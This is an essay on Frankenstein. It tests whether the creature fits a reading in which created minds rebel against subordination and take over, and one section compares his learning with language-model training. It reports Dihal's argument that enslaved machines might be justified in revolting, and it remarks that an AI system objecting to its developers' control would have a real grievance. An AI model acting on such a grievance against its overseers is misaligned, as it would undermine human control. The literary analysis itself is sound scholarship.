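Felix teaches Safie to read from *The Ruins* (1791), the French writer Volney's meditation on the fall of empires. The creature understands it only because Felix explains it. He learns about war, property and rank, but the lessons about family life hurt him more. He hears how fathers dote on their babies and mothers devote their lives to them, and he can remember no one who did this for him. He wishes he had stayed in the forest and known nothing beyond hunger, thirst and heat.

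In August he finds a leather bag in the wood with three books in it, all in French. Goethe's *The Sorrows of Werter* is about a sensitive young man who kills himself over a woman he cannot have. The creature weeps for Werter and learns gloom from him. Plutarch's *Lives*, biographies of Greek and Roman statesmen, draws his thoughts away from himself. He prefers the peaceable lawgivers Numa, Solon and Lycurgus to Romulus and Theseus, and he thinks the De Laceys shaped how he read the book. He says he might have felt differently if his introduction to humanity had been a young soldier eager for glory and slaughter.

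The third book, *Paradise Lost*, affects him most. In Milton's poem, Satan leads a failed revolt of angels against God and then brings about the fall of Adam and Eve. The creature reads it as a true history, as he read the others, and compares himself with its characters. Like Adam, he came into the world with no link to any other living being. But God made Adam perfect and happy and watched over him. When the creature envies the cottagers' happiness, he thinks he is more like Satan. Then he reads Victor's journal, which he has carried in his pocket since he left Ingolstadt, and learns that his maker found him disgusting. He reflects that he is lonelier than Satan, who had other devils for company.

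The creature compares himself with Satan because both are shut out and envious, and he has little interest in the war against God. A born rebel might admire that revolt, especially since Milton, as the Marymount notes to Shelley observe, gave Satan an independence and individuality that win a reader's sympathy. On the glacier the creature tells Victor that he ought to be Victor's Adam, but is instead "the fallen angel, whom thou drivest from joy for no misdeed". He complains that his maker threw him out before he had done anything wrong, whereas Milton's Satan falls because he rebelled.

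In the same speech he offers to be docile to Victor, his "natural lord and king", if Victor will do his part. He may be flattering Victor, but a creature who objected to having a lord would be unlikely to choose those words. This counts against premise 3, that he is fighting the inferior position itself. He fully adopts the rebel's role only much later. He tells Walton that evil became his good when he murdered Elizabeth, nearly quoting Milton's Satan.

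### How he comes to kill

The creature kills for the first time about eighteen months after he wakes. Ill treatment, unmet need and his own reasoning all lead him to kill, and the role of each changes from stage to stage.

Victor flees on the night he brings the creature to life, but the creature does not know for most of a year that anyone abandoned him. He remembers only light, darkness and cold from that night. At this stage, abandonment harms him by leaving him with nobody to look after him or speak up for him. He resents it only later, when he has learned what parents do and then read Victor's journal, and can conclude that he had a maker who ought to have stayed.

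The creature remains peaceful after the first attacks on him. When villagers bruise him badly with stones, he hides, and soon afterwards he secretly cuts firewood for the next people he finds.

The creature has far more to lose with the De Laceys, and he prepares for months before he knocks. He has realized that people fear his looks but not his voice, so he waits until the blind father is alone. The plan nearly succeeds. De Lacey tells him that even if he were a criminal, shutting him out of human society could only drive him "to desperation, and not instigate [him] to virtue". Then Felix comes home and beats the creature, who says he could have torn Felix limb from limb but held back.

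That night he howls in the woods and declares "everlasting war against the species". By the next afternoon he has reasoned himself out of violence. He decides that he was too hasty and a fool to let the young people see him so soon, and that he should win over the old man first and let him prepare the others. He goes back to the hovel to try again, and overhears Felix giving up the cottage because his father's life is in danger and the women will never recover from the shock. Having lost the only people he had, he gives in to the revenge he had put aside after the beating. With no human being within reach, he burns the cottage in what he calls a kind of insanity.

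The creature grows more bitter as he walks to Geneva through the winter. One of the first warm days of spring makes him gentle again, and he dares to be happy. That same day he saves a girl from a river, and her companion shoots him. His wound takes weeks to heal, and he vows eternal hatred to all mankind. Ill treatment is the main cause of his hatred at this point. But he says that his sense of the injustice and ingratitude of the shooting made his suffering worse, and he could not have had that sense without some idea of what people owe each other.

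The creature is lonely when he seizes William outside Geneva, and he hopes that so young a boy will have no prejudices. This hope again relies on Locke's idea of the blank slate. It is disappointed, perhaps because William has already heard about ogres and takes him for one. The creature tells the boy that he will never see his father again. When he hears the name Frankenstein, he answers that William belongs to his enemy and will be his first victim. By his own account, he then grabbed the boy's throat to silence him. That makes the death sound partly accidental, but he had just said he would kill William, and he claps his hands when he sees that the boy is dead.

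The creature hopes to befriend William but kills him within moments, in a rage. That makes it hard to accept the claim in *Monster of the Enlightenment*, a 2026 Liberties essay on del Toro's film, that he kills the child in cold blood. "In cold blood" would better describe how he frames Justine.

Justine has never seen the creature. She happens to walk past while he is brooding over the portrait of a beautiful woman who, he feels sure, would have looked at him with disgust. He decides that Justine is one of those who smile at everyone but him, and slips the portrait into the folds of her dress. He credits "the lessons of Felix, and the sanguinary laws of man" with teaching him how to do this. He chooses her out of resentment, but framing her also takes reasoning, because he has to foresee what a court will conclude when she is found with a portrait the dead child was wearing. In the 1831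 text, he finds her asleep in a barn and persuades himself that the crime is her fault because a woman like her could never love him.

Fara writes that the creature was innocent at first and learned from his human mentors how to behave like a monster. This is true of the trick he plays on Justine but of little else. He saw the cottagers treat each other kindly every day, and the bloodshed described in Volney's book disgusted him. Fara also thinks he turns to murder to survive, but none of the murders makes him safer.

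The creature differs from the mind in Premise 3, which struggles to escape subordination to people. Until he reaches Geneva, he wants people to accept him, and they refuse. He is miserable when he learns that society despises anyone without money or family, but he doesn't attack anyone to gain rank. Because he needs company, rejection drives him to despair, and cruelty then turns his despair into hatred. He first uses reason to restrain this hatred, and later to act on it by framing Justine.

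### Neglect and rejection

The view that neglect made the creature violent is about as old as the book. Percy Shelley wrote, in a review published only after his death, "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked." Later writers have meant different things by neglect, not all of which concern the creature's feelings.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist who studies technology, takes Victor's failure as a model for modern invention. In Resilience's *Frankenstein* (2017), he argues that people pursue power through science before they recognize their responsibilities, if they ever do, and that the damage happens in between. He calls this "Frankenstein's problem", and his examples include the atomic bomb and the surveillance systems that Edward Snowden exposed. He also complains that the technologists who were then warning about AI mostly wanted to fund more AI research. He thought one of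 their open letters read like something Victor and his colleagues at Ingolstadt might have written.

Winner's argument applies even to inventions without minds. A bomb has no needs to neglect, and Winner points out that it can't speak for itself, so critics and whistleblowers have to speak instead. On this account, Victor neglects his duty to think about where his invention will fit into the world. That charge is fair, but it explains less about the creature, who would have gained little from a careful plan for his place in society if everyone still ran away from him.

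Eileen Hunt reads the creature as a person. *Mary Shelley and the Rights of the Child* (Penn Press, 2017), which she published as Eileen Hunt Botting, treats the novel as a thought experiment about a man who uses science to create a human life without a woman and then leaves it. In the Nanovic Institute's *Professor wins ACLS fellowship to explore political philosophy in Mary Shelley's Frankenstein*, she says teaching the novel led her to see the creature as an abandoned baby who has to raise himself. He searches for the food, shelter and love he should have had from birth.

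Of these, love is the only one whose absence explains the violence. The creature finds his own food and shelter, and when he is hungry he moves on without attacking anyone. Botting quotes his wish to "live in the interchange of those sympathies necessary for my being" to show that he claims a child's right to love. In the novel those words are part of his demand for a female companion, which he makes after killing William. Botting's general point stands, because earlier the same day he told Victor that a maker owes his creature affection. But by the end of his story he asks for an equal. A father's kindness might have been enough when he first held out his hand to Victor, and by then he has stopped expecting it.

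In *Unmaking People*, Despina Kakoudaki (2018) thinks readers spend too much time on how and why Victor makes the creature, and too little on how and why people reject him. After Victor makes him with science, society unmakes him by refusing to treat him as a person, which leaves him in a state of social death. Because he wakes in an adult body, nobody gives him the protection a child would get. Kakoudaki blames Shelley's 1831 introduction for drawing attention back to his making, because it presents horror at the creature as the proper response to a blasphemous act. Victor seems to feel that the creature's origin is reason enough to reject him, and she compares this to racist claims that people's origins determine their place in society. She notes that the creature never blames his troubles on being artificial.

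The events of the novel support her reading. The shepherd, the villagers, Felix, the man with the gun and William all recoil from the creature without knowing that someone made him. They see a huge, hideous man. So the novel gives little support to the idea that artificial beings, as such, are bound to come into conflict with humans.

In Shelley's novel, people reject the creature because of his appearance. The blind man listens to him, while the people who can see him run or attack, and his own reflection frightens him. Kakoudaki therefore goes too far when she calls the rejection unexplainable and contrasts it with Godwin's novel *Caleb Williams*, where a reader can see why a powerful man hunts down his servant. But Shelley doesn't explain why appearance matters so much, especially to Victor, who chose the creature's features himself.

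A more political version of the neglect reading draws on the ideas of Shelley's mother, the philosopher Mary Wollstonecraft. According to an essay in Liberties, Wollstonecraft went to Paris in 1792 to write about the Revolution and saw friends imprisoned and guillotined. She still argued in a 1794 book that people are naturally good. She thought the French had turned cruel because the monarchy had oppressed them and kept them ignorant. The essay compares this view with the creature's plea on the glacier, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend."

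Wollstonecraft expects oppressed people to be violent when they revolt, but she blames the violence on the oppression and expects it to pass as people grow freer and wiser. Like Hunt's, her view doesn't support premise 3 itself, only the conditional claim that a mind may turn on those who mistreat it. Her account also fits the novel only loosely. The people the creature meets reject him one at a time, mostly out of fright. No government oppresses him, and he can't overthrow anyone to improve his position.

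### The case against the creature

Nearly all the evidence for the neglect reading comes from the creature, who tells his story to persuade Victor to make him a companion. He accompanies almost every crime he describes with a reason to pity him. Walton, who has heard all this from Victor, isn't moved for long. He compares the creature to someone who throws a torch into a group of buildings and then sits in the ruins lamenting. Walton thinks the creature is sorry only because his victim has escaped him.

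The creature also plans his crimes too well for pain alone to explain them. Before he burns the cottage, he piles fuel around it and waits for the moon to set. He frames a stranger within minutes of killing a child. He later kills Clerval and Elizabeth, who had done him no harm, because Victor loves them.

Ill treatment is not enough to make someone a murderer, since other characters in the novel suffer great injustice without killing anyone. Felix rescues Safie's father from an unjust death sentence, and the French government punishes his family, the De Laceys, by taking their fortune and banishing them. The man he saved then cheats him. Felix becomes deeply unhappy, but he goes without food so that his father can eat, and brings his sister the first white flower of the spring. He is violent only once, when he thinks the creature is attacking his father.

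A defender of the neglect reading can answer that Felix always had his father and sister, while the creature had nobody. This is a good answer, but it narrows the claim to say that cruelty leads to murder only in someone who is also completely alone. The novel contains just one such person, and another being in his position might have stayed in the forest.

His last speech is the best test of his honesty, because Victor is dead and Walton has nothing to give him. He still complains about Felix and about the man who shot him, which suggests that he believed his grievances all along. But he no longer offers them as a full excuse. He calls himself "the slave, not the master" of the impulse to kill Elizabeth, and a few sentences later he says that he had willingly chosen evil. He also admits that envy set him off when he learned that Victor still hoped to be happy. If his crimes disgusted him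 even as he committed them, misery had not destroyed his sense of right and wrong. The speech fits the view that neglect explains how he became a murderer much better than the view that neglect makes him innocent.

### Compared with the training of a language model

A language model is an AI system that learns by predicting text, most of which humans wrote. During training, the model reads part of a passage and estimates how likely each possible next word is. A program compares the estimate with the real next word and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. This repeats over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further, with examples, ratings and practice tasks, until it behaves as an assistant or agent.

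The creature and language models both learn language, and much of what they know about people, from words meant for somebody else, and they pick up whatever else those words contain. The creature repeats what he heard about the "slothful Asiatics" as if it were historical fact. Falk gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which was asked to continue a sentence about what a woman wore as she walked into a boardroom and put her in a high school uniform. The creature can't tell an epic poem from a history book, and a model also has to learn from context which of its texts are fiction.

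But people also learn in this way. According to Finn's (2021) review, Hunt's later book *Artificial Life After Frankenstein* argues that we are all "artificial intelligences" because culture constructs us. If so, an education in human culture doesn't suggest that a mind will behave like the creature, since every human has had one.

The differences between his learning and a language model's matter more for his violence. The creature burned his hand months before he learned the word "fire", whereas a language model learns the word from millions of sentences and has no body. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI, makes a similar point in Alphr's *Frankenstein, AI and humanity’s love of fearing technology*, calling the creature's learning "very embodied". She notes that the Go champion Lee Sedol had played roughly 5,000 games in his life, while the program AlphaGo played several million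 against itself. In 2018, Singler also thought a machine would take far too long to learn by listening to people. Language models have since learned very successfully from human language, but they needed far more of it than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime, so she was right about the difference in scale.

The creature also lives one continuous life and remembers each rejection. By the time William screams at him, villagers have attacked him, Felix has beaten him and a man has shot him. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time, and an insult in one conversation has no effect on the next unless they give the model a memory or train it on its past conversations. Nothing in that training corresponds to the winter the creature spends alone in a hovel, watching a family through a crack. Hunger, pain and loneliness drive him to the cottage door, but the usual account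 of how models learn includes none of these. Whether models feel anything is an open question.

Falk suggests that the creature's real trouble was his reading, and that he might not have felt so persecuted if it had not programmed him "to crave human acceptance". This remark comes at the end of a paper that mainly argues that fear of superhuman machines distracts people from the stupid ones they already use. Falk borrows from Immanuel Kant a distinction between lacking the right concepts, which learning can cure, and misapplying the concepts one has, which is more dangerous. He puts the creature in the first group and the AI of his day in the second. His examples, GPT-2 and a 2014 image classifier that could sort pictures into only a thousand categories, are now outdated.

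This gets the order of events in the novel wrong. The creature longs to join the De Laceys on the night after he first watches them, before he knows a single word. Later he learns from Milton that a maker can care for what he makes and that Adam had an Eve, and he soon curses Victor and dreams of an Eve of his own. Reading gives him a standard by which to call his loneliness an injustice. Falk is right to that extent, because a creature who had never heard of parents would have been just as lonely but would have had nobody to blame for it.

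Falk's remark fits a language model better than it fits the creature. A model has no life before it is trained on text, so it could not already have longed for company. If it writes that it is lonely and wants people to accept it, the most likely source is the large amount of human writing on that subject, including the creature's speeches, or the later training that shaped it as an assistant. Researchers have begun to test whether stories about AI change how models behave. Developers can also change the text a model is trained on and which answers they reward. Victor had no such control over the creature, who found his books in a wood.

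## Whether the creature is a servant or a slave

Premise 2 of the rebellion reading is that humans hold the made mind in an inferior position. Almost everyone who sees the creature treats him as less than a person, but contempt alone doesn't make him a servant or a slave. A servant has work to do and someone to answer to, and a slave has an owner who will usually try to get him back if he runs away. Victor gives the creature no work and is overjoyed to find the creature gone from his rooms.

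### What Victor wanted

Victor is unlikely to have spent nearly two years building the creature as a labourer. When he arrives at Ingolstadt, he has "a contempt for the uses of modern natural philosophy", the subject now called science. He admires the alchemists because they sought "immortality and power", and he resents giving up their grand fantasies for "realities of little worth". His most practical ambition is to rid the human body of disease, but even there he wants glory and thinks wealth an inferior object. In his account of building the creature, he never wonders what the creature will do once alive.

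Victor does look forward to the gratitude of his new species, and Romantic Circles notes how self-centred his language has become by the time he boasts of it. A defender of premise 2 could fairly say that he is already planning an inferior race that owes its maker everything. But he imagines these inferiors as happy children who bless him, and he plans no work for them. He also has little experience of command. He recalls that in his parents' house nobody gave orders and everyone tried to please everyone else.

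Victor abandons even this plan on the night the creature wakes. He gives the creature no name, task or instructions. Victor first gives him an order nearly two years later, on the glacier, telling him to go away and then immediately to stay and be trampled. The creature's only regular work is for the De Laceys, who never asked for it, don't know he exists and credit their firewood to a "good spirit". Felix's lessons had taught him to expect the life of a vagabond and a slave, but he is only a vagabond.

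### The servant in Skidelsky's lecture

Some modern retellings say the creature was made to serve. In *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, a lecture at Bard College that is mostly about later inventors, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2024) describes a being made from dead body parts and animated by a battery "to serve its idealistic master". Shelley mentions no battery, and her Victor is a student, not the medical doctor of the lecture. Those slips are minor, but the word "serve" is more misleading. It fits poorly with a passage Skidelsky quotes a page later, in which Victor hopes that a new species will bless him.

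Skidelsky asks whether people can control the machine before it controls them. *Frankenstein* bears on that question only if the creature starts out under Victor's control, but Victor never controls him in the novel. Robots do start out under human control in stories from *R.U.R.* onwards, and Skidelsky has apparently given Shelley's creature the same beginning, as a servant.

The idea of a servant doesn't fit the rest of his argument, either. He treats Victor as the first of three Frankensteins who set out to create gods and created monsters, and someone who sets out to make a god presumably doesn't expect it to take orders. The second Frankenstein is John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked on early computers and the hydrogen bomb. The third is the billionaires, scientists and philosophers who now hope to build superintelligent AI.

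Mistaking the creature for a servant who turns on his master also changes the moral. In the novel, Victor never controlled the creature. He ran away from him, and the next time they met, Victor tried to kill him. If Victor's error were losing control of a servant, the lesson would be that a maker who wants to avoid Victor's fate should keep tighter control.

### Two speeches about rank

The best evidence for premise 2 is how the creature talks about lords, masters and slaves. On the glacier he says he won't be tempted to set himself against Victor. He offers to obey Victor as his "natural lord and king" if Victor also does his part, "the which thou owest me".

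The creature calls Victor his "natural lord and king" because Victor made him, and he doesn't dispute that rank. The word "also" makes his obedience one half of an exchange, and "owest" makes Victor's half a debt. A slave's obedience doesn't depend on what the master does in return. The creature is talking like a subject who accepts his king and reminds him that kings have duties. If Victor had been holding him in an inferior position, the creature would want to be released, but he is asking Victor to start acting as his lord, which Victor has never done.

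The creature is harsher at the end of the same conversation. He says he would gladly exchange kindness with human beings, but their senses make that impossible, and he refuses "the submission of abject slavery". He uses "slavery" to mean putting up with injuries without taking revenge, not forced labor. Romantic Circles finds echoes of the phrase throughout the last third of the novel, as he and Victor compete to master each other's will, and political overtones in this mainly psychological contest.

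The creature gives the second speech on Orkney, after Victor has torn up the female body. He describes the cold and hunger he endured while following Victor from Switzerland, and asks whether Victor dares to break his promise. He calls Victor "Slave" only after Victor says that he does break it. He says that he reasoned with Victor before and that Victor has proved unworthy of it. He then tells Victor, "You are my creator, but I am your master," and orders him to obey.

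The creature tells Victor, "You are my creator, but I am your master; obey!" Taken alone, the line reverses their ranks, and the "but" concedes that a creator would normally be the superior. Yet the creature's only order is that Victor keep his promise to make him a companion. He has given up on Victor's sense of duty and is trying to force him to perform the same duty with threats. Victor refuses, and the creature finds that he can ruin Victor's life but can't make him obey. A few sentences later he calls Victor "my tyrant and tormentor", which is not how a master would usually describe a slave.

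In both speeches the creature wants Victor to do what he owes him. He doesn't ask for freedom, because he already goes wherever he likes. On the glacier he offers to obey Victor in return, but by Orkney he is trying to get what he is owed by demanding that Victor obey him.

Later the creature does seem to want power for its own sake. During the chase north he leaves Victor an inscription declaring that his reign is not yet over: "you live, and my power is complete." Victor has nothing left to give him by then, so the creature can't be demanding something he is owed. This is the best evidence in the novel that he comes to enjoy ruling, though he rules only Victor, whom he keeps alive to suffer.

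Victor calls himself a slave before the creature does. He says he was the slave of his creature during a period that included his journey to Britain. In England he visits the tomb of John Hampden, who had resisted Charles I, and for an instant dares "to shake off my chains". Romantic Circles compares this passage with *The Prisoner of Chillon*, which Byron wrote near Geneva in the summer of 1816, because both treat slavery as a condition of the mind as well as the body.

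A reader might therefore be a little wary of the Orkney speech, which only Victor reports and which neatly fits his view of himself. But Walton hears the creature's last speech directly, and in it the creature says he was the slave, not the master, of the impulse to kill Elizabeth. The University of Pennsylvania's editorial note *I was the slave, not the master* treats this as a recantation of what he said on Orkney and suggests that both men were slaves to their antagonism. That seems right, and it makes these passages weaker evidence for premise 2 than they first appear, because the slavery in them concerns control of a person's will and involves no owner with a claim to anyone's labour.

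### Canning and the West Indian slaves

George Canning, the foreign secretary, made an early comparison between the creature and actual slaves in a speech on 16 March 1824, which Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records. He was presenting an order for Trinidad that would end the whipping of women, stop overseers from driving men to work with the whip, and let slaves buy their freedom. The abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton wanted to go further and free the slaves' children. When Buxton interrupted to explain that he wasn't proposing to free the adults, Canning said he was happy to hear it but attacked the idea anyway.

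Canning claimed that a slave had a man's strength and a child's intellect. He said that turning a slave loose would be like creating the creature in "a recent romance", whose maker gave him the sinews of a giant but could not give him "a perception of right and wrong". This is a poor description of Shelley's creature, who argues about right and wrong at length. In *Black Frankenstein at the Bicentennial*, published in The Common Reader, the literary scholar Elizabeth Young writes that Canning most likely had the stage version in mind.

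Canning's comparison also counts against the rebellion reading. In it, Parliament would be the maker and emancipation the act that creates the monster. He expects danger from freeing people too soon, whereas under premise 3 the danger comes from oppressing them. He was borrowing a famous story to argue for slow reform, and he made no claim about what Shelley meant.

In the same debate, an abolitionist speaker read out advertisements for runaways from West Indian newspapers, which identified people by their flogging scars and by the letters that owners had branded on their shoulders, breasts and cheeks. One woman, Sarah, said her owner had abandoned her and sent her into the bushes to die. Her story is the closest of these to the creature's, but the newspaper still listed her as a runaway who belonged to someone, whereas Victor would never have advertised to get the creature back.

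### What Shelley may have intended

Canning's speech is evidence of how people used the story, but Shelley's own intentions are harder to establish. The historian Jason Kelly (2018), in *Slavery and Race in Frankenstein*, argues that she used the creature to represent Europeans' fears of the people they had enslaved. She and Percy Shelley opposed slavery and gave up sugar in their tea as a protest. At Easter 1816, weeks before she began the novel, a man named Bussa organized a large revolt in Barbados, and Kelly reasons that she would have heard of it. He also cites the creature's yellow skin and black hair as evidence. The Shelleys' physician, William Lawrence, popularized the theories of Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, who divided humankind into five races, so Kelly thinks Shelley could expect readers to read skin colour as a sign of race.

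Walton's first impressions support part of this. When he takes Victor aboard, he notes that Victor is a European, unlike the other traveller, who had looked like "a savage inhabitant of some undiscovered island". He draws this racial contrast before he knows anything about either of them. But a racial outsider is not necessarily a slave. The creature's yellow skin would place him in Blumenbach's Mongolian race, which suggests Asia more than the Caribbean. Kelly also cites no letter or diary entry in which Shelley connects the creature with slavery, so his case for her intentions rests on what she probably knew.

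H. L. Malchow did connect the creature with the Caribbean. His 1993 article on images of race in nineteenth-century Britain is one of Kelly's sources. In a passage quoted in *frankenstein and race*, he finds that the creature's description suggests "the standard description of the black man" in writing about the West Indies and the exploration of West Africa. This claim is about the images Shelley and her readers had in mind, and it could be true even if she never thought of a slave while writing. *frankenstein and race* itself allows that she may not have intended to create a racial outsider. The plot explains at least the creature's great size, since Victor found small parts too slow to work with.

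Young makes the most modest claim about the novel. She says it has no overt discussion of the creature's race, but she finds a racial politics implicit in it. Her essay and her book *Black Frankenstein* (2008) are mainly about what Americans later did with the story. In 1831 Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia that killed some sixty white people. In the debate that followed, Thomas Dew, a defender of slavery, repeated Canning's sentence almost word for word. Turner's own account also appeared in 1831, in the words of Thomas Gray, a white man who had interviewed him. One journalist was struck by its eloquence, which Young compares with the creature's. She could have added that the creature's words also reach the public only after someone else has written them down.

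The comedian and activist Dick Gregory, who had cheered for the monster as a child in a St Louis cinema, used the comparison against white America. In 1968 he explained that he hadn't been frightened because the monster "was chasing what was chasing me". He saw the film as a parable of the ghetto, which white people had created and was now turning on them. Young thinks the story has generally served radicals better than conservatives, since it condemns the maker and can defend the supposed monster. Gregory's version contains premises 2 and 3, but he got them from Karloff's film and American history.

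People have cast many other groups as the monster. Crossref-it.info's *Images of the monster*, which summarizes research by Chris Baldick, lists the working classes, trade unions, Irish nationalists and the inhabitants of Birmingham. Halberstam, in *Making Monsters*, writes of the monster's "infinite interpretability" and argues that critics shouldn't interpret him through race, class and gender separately. The monster is so adaptable that he can stand for slaves whether or not Shelley was thinking of them. Still, not every reading is equally good. The creature resembles a slave in the way people see him, but Victor did not make him to serve.

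### Robots, slave revolts and lost authority

The comparison with slavery is much stronger for machines that have work to do. Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* (2020) starts from the old dream of a life of ease, which some people have achieved by making an exploited underclass do their work. Machines could do that work instead, which raises no question of justice if they supply only muscle power but may raise one if they have minds. Dihal argues that because human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might also be justified in trying to break free. She compares fictional robot uprisings with the history of slave revolts, using *R.U.R.*, Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels (2014–2016).

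*Frankenstein* is not one of her three cases. Her chapter appears in *AI Narratives*, which also has a chapter by Beth Singler on stories about AI as parent and child. The creature, who calls Victor his father, seems closer to that subject.

Premise 3 is a prediction that a subordinate mind will revolt. Dihal asks whether revolt would be wrong, a question the rebellion reading leaves out. Her defence of revolt depends on the machines having minds that can be wronged by servitude, and on their fighting to escape it. The creature meets the first condition but not the second, because none of his crimes frees anyone from servitude.

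Mudede (2024), in *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, complains that the robots in films have forgotten the slave revolts that their own revolts draw on. At the end of *Blade Runner*, the rebel android Roy Batty dies recalling the marvels he has seen in space. Mudede would rather hear from the slave in Voltaire's *Candide*, whose masters cut off his hand after a sugar mill caught his finger, and his leg after he tried to run away. The slave tells two travellers that this is how Europeans get their sugar. Mudede's comparison also helps test whether the creature is a slave. In his last speech, the creature's grievances are against Felix and the man who shot him, and he has no memories of a master or forced labour.

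In *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?*, Oancea (2025) treats the maker's authority as the main issue. She compares Victor with Pygmalion, the sculptor in Ovid who falls in love with his ivory statue and marries her after Venus brings her to life. Oancea suggests that a made being becomes threatening when its maker loses authority over it and it begins to challenge and compete with him. Unlike the statue, the creature competes with his maker, and Oancea quotes both of the creature's speeches about rank. She thinks Victor defends his authority so fiercely because he can tell that the creature is already stronger than a man, and she likens his attitude to that of colonists towards native peoples.

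This explanation works quite well for Orkney but not for the night the creature wakes. Victor is terrified that night of a newborn who has challenged nobody, and he can't lose authority he has never exercised. Oancea herself notices that Victor rejects the creature before the creature has done anything wrong. She also observes that the statue wakes to her maker's love and might have ended up like the creature without it. The lack of love explains this novel better than the loss of authority does, because a lord who kept firm control of the creature but gave him no affection would still have left him lonely.

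### Justine and the second creature

Justine is one of two characters who fit premise 2 better than the creature does. She is a servant, although Elizabeth insists in a letter that in Geneva this doesn't mean "a sacrifice of the dignity of a human being". When Elizabeth speaks up for her at the trial, the public becomes angrier and accuses Justine of "the blackest ingratitude". The people of Geneva wrongly believe a story rather like the rebellion reading, in which a dependant turns on the household that raised her, and Justine dies because of it.

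The unfinished female is the only being in the novel made for a purpose. She is to be the creature's companion in exile, on terms that he and Victor have settled without her. On Orkney, Victor realizes that she will probably be "a thinking and reasoning animal" and may refuse to honour a bargain made before she existed. She is the character closest to the artificial mind in the rebellion reading, because she has an assigned role and a maker who fears she will reject it. But Victor destroys her before she wakes, so his fear is not evidence of what she would have done.

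Premise 2 is true of the creature only if an inferior position can mean having no position at all. He is an outcast who feels the contempt of others as keenly as any servant could, but unlike AI systems, he has no work, owner or orders. Companies build AI systems to be useful, tell them what to do, and decide how long to keep running them, so an AI system that objected to this treatment would have a grievance that Shelley's creature never had.

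## Whether the creature's kind would have displaced humanity

Premise 4 is that a created mind, once free, will seek to dominate humans and other species. The creature has been free since the night he woke, but the only person he ever tries to rule is Victor. To support the claim about whole species, defenders of the premise rely on children he never has. Victor imagines these children while he is on Orkney, shortly before he destroys the companion who might have been their mother.

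### What Victor fears

Victor worries about the companion herself before he worries about her descendants. He can't predict her character any more than he could predict the creature's, and he fears she might be "ten thousand times more malignant" than the creature and enjoy murder for its own sake. She would not be bound by the creature's oath to keep away from people. The two might hate each other. She might also prefer the beauty of human men and leave him, alone again and with a new grievance.

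Victor only then thinks of children. He expects the pair to breed even if they go to the New World, and he pictures "a race of devils" that would make human existence "precarious and full of terror". He asks himself whether he has any right to secure his own peace if doing so might end the human race.

Victor's reasoning is weakest where he assumes that the creature's children would be "devils". He has just admitted that he can't predict the companion's character, yet he feels sure what her descendants would be like. He gives no reason to think that wickedness would pass from parent to child. The creature was gentle until people attacked him, and his children, unlike him, would have parents who looked like them and wanted them.

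The children are also Victor's idea. When the creature describes his future in South America, he mentions a bed of dried leaves, the sun, simple food and a quiet death, but no family. Victor could reasonably guess that a couple might have children, but he goes much further, without any prompting from the creature, when he treats those children as a plan for conquest.

Victor's way of thinking about population was familiar in Shelley's family. In 1798 Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, partly to refute the belief of her father, William Godwin, that human beings could improve almost without limit. Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and he described the contest between wandering tribes as "a struggle for existence". Godwin published a book-length reply in 1820. Victor never mentions food, but he reasons as Malthus did when he moves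 from considering two individuals to considering how many descendants they might have.

When Frankenstein acts on this reasoning, he tears the body apart in what he calls "a sensation of madness". Returning to clear the laboratory, he almost feels that he has mangled a living human being. He packs the remains into a basket with stones and waits for a cloud to cover the moon before sinking them at sea. On his deathbed he gives Walton a calmer defence. He says he owed the creature happiness but owed more to his "fellow-creatures", because they had more happiness or misery at stake. In 1831 Shelley changed that phrase to "beings of my own species", which makes the contest between two species more explicit than it was in 1818.

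### The creature's war on humankind

The creature says things that sound like premise 4. He declares war on the human species after the beating and vows hatred after the shooting. Recalling the minutes after he killed William, he tells Victor he is surprised that he did not "rush among mankind, and perish in the attempt to destroy them". He also says that if he cannot inspire love, he will cause fear. A defender of the premise can reasonably argue that we should take such frequent declarations of hostility seriously.

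The creature imagines attacking humanity but expects to die in the attempt, so he can hardly be planning to rule the survivors. He also sees war as a response to how people have treated him, and tells Victor that if anyone were kind to him, he would for that one's sake "make peace with the whole kind". Although he vows war on humanity, his victims are all people close to Victor, and the novel reports no attack on anyone he passes while following Victor from Switzerland to Scotland.

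The creature's description of how he would live counts against his threats. He says his food "is not that of man", since he kills no lambs or kids and can live on acorns and berries, but this is only partly true. He steals the De Laceys' food until he sees that they are going hungry. Near the end of the novel, while fleeing across the far north, he takes a household's entire store of winter food. He can eat what people eat, and whether he leaves it for them depends on how he feels about them. His descendants would have the same appetite but might not have his restraint, so they could threaten humans by eating their food, even if they hated no one.

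### Dominy and Yeakel's calculation

In *Frankenstein and the Horrors of Competitive Exclusion*, published in BioScience in October 2016, Dartmouth College anthropologist Nathaniel Dominy and University of California, Merced ecologist Justin Yeakel tried to work out whether the creature's kind would have displaced humanity. Competitive exclusion is the principle that when two species live on the same limiting resource, one will eventually displace the other. The biologist Georgii Gause developed it in the 1930s by making species of yeast and of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, compete for food (Simha, 2022). *Stochastic competitive exclusion leads to a cascade of species extinctions* (2016) traces the mathematics to Vito Volterra in 1926. Dominy credits Shelley with grasping the idea a century before anyone formally defined it.

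Dominy and Yeakel modeled humans using population densities from 1816, the year Shelley began writing, and the creatures using details from the novel. According to Malone (2016), in *'Frankenstein' predicted concept key to modern biology*, they relied on the creature being eight feet tall, eating a wider variety of foods than humans do, and healing after a gunshot. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Find That Frankenstein’s Monster Could Have Wiped Out Humanity* reports that they used such details to estimate that the creatures' population would grow 1.5 times as fast as the human one. They also assumed that the creatures would limit the human population more than humans would limit the creatures' (Collins, *Victor Frankenstein*).

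They then ran two scenarios. If the creatures stayed in Europe, humans could be extinct as early as the year 6006, which is 4,188 years after the novel came out, an interval Smithsonian magazine also gives. If the pair went to South America, they would meet fewer people, multiply faster, fill the continent and then spread back to Europe, and humans would disappear sooner. In a statement from Dartmouth, Dominy said a founding population of two could drive humans to extinction in "as little as 4,000 years."

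Accounts of the European scenario differ. The Christian Science Monitor's *A female Frankenstein would lead to humanity's extinction, say scientists*, which draws on interviews with both men, reports that Europe's human population was probably large enough to hold the creatures off. But it adds that the creatures' low death rate made coexistence between the two species doubtful.

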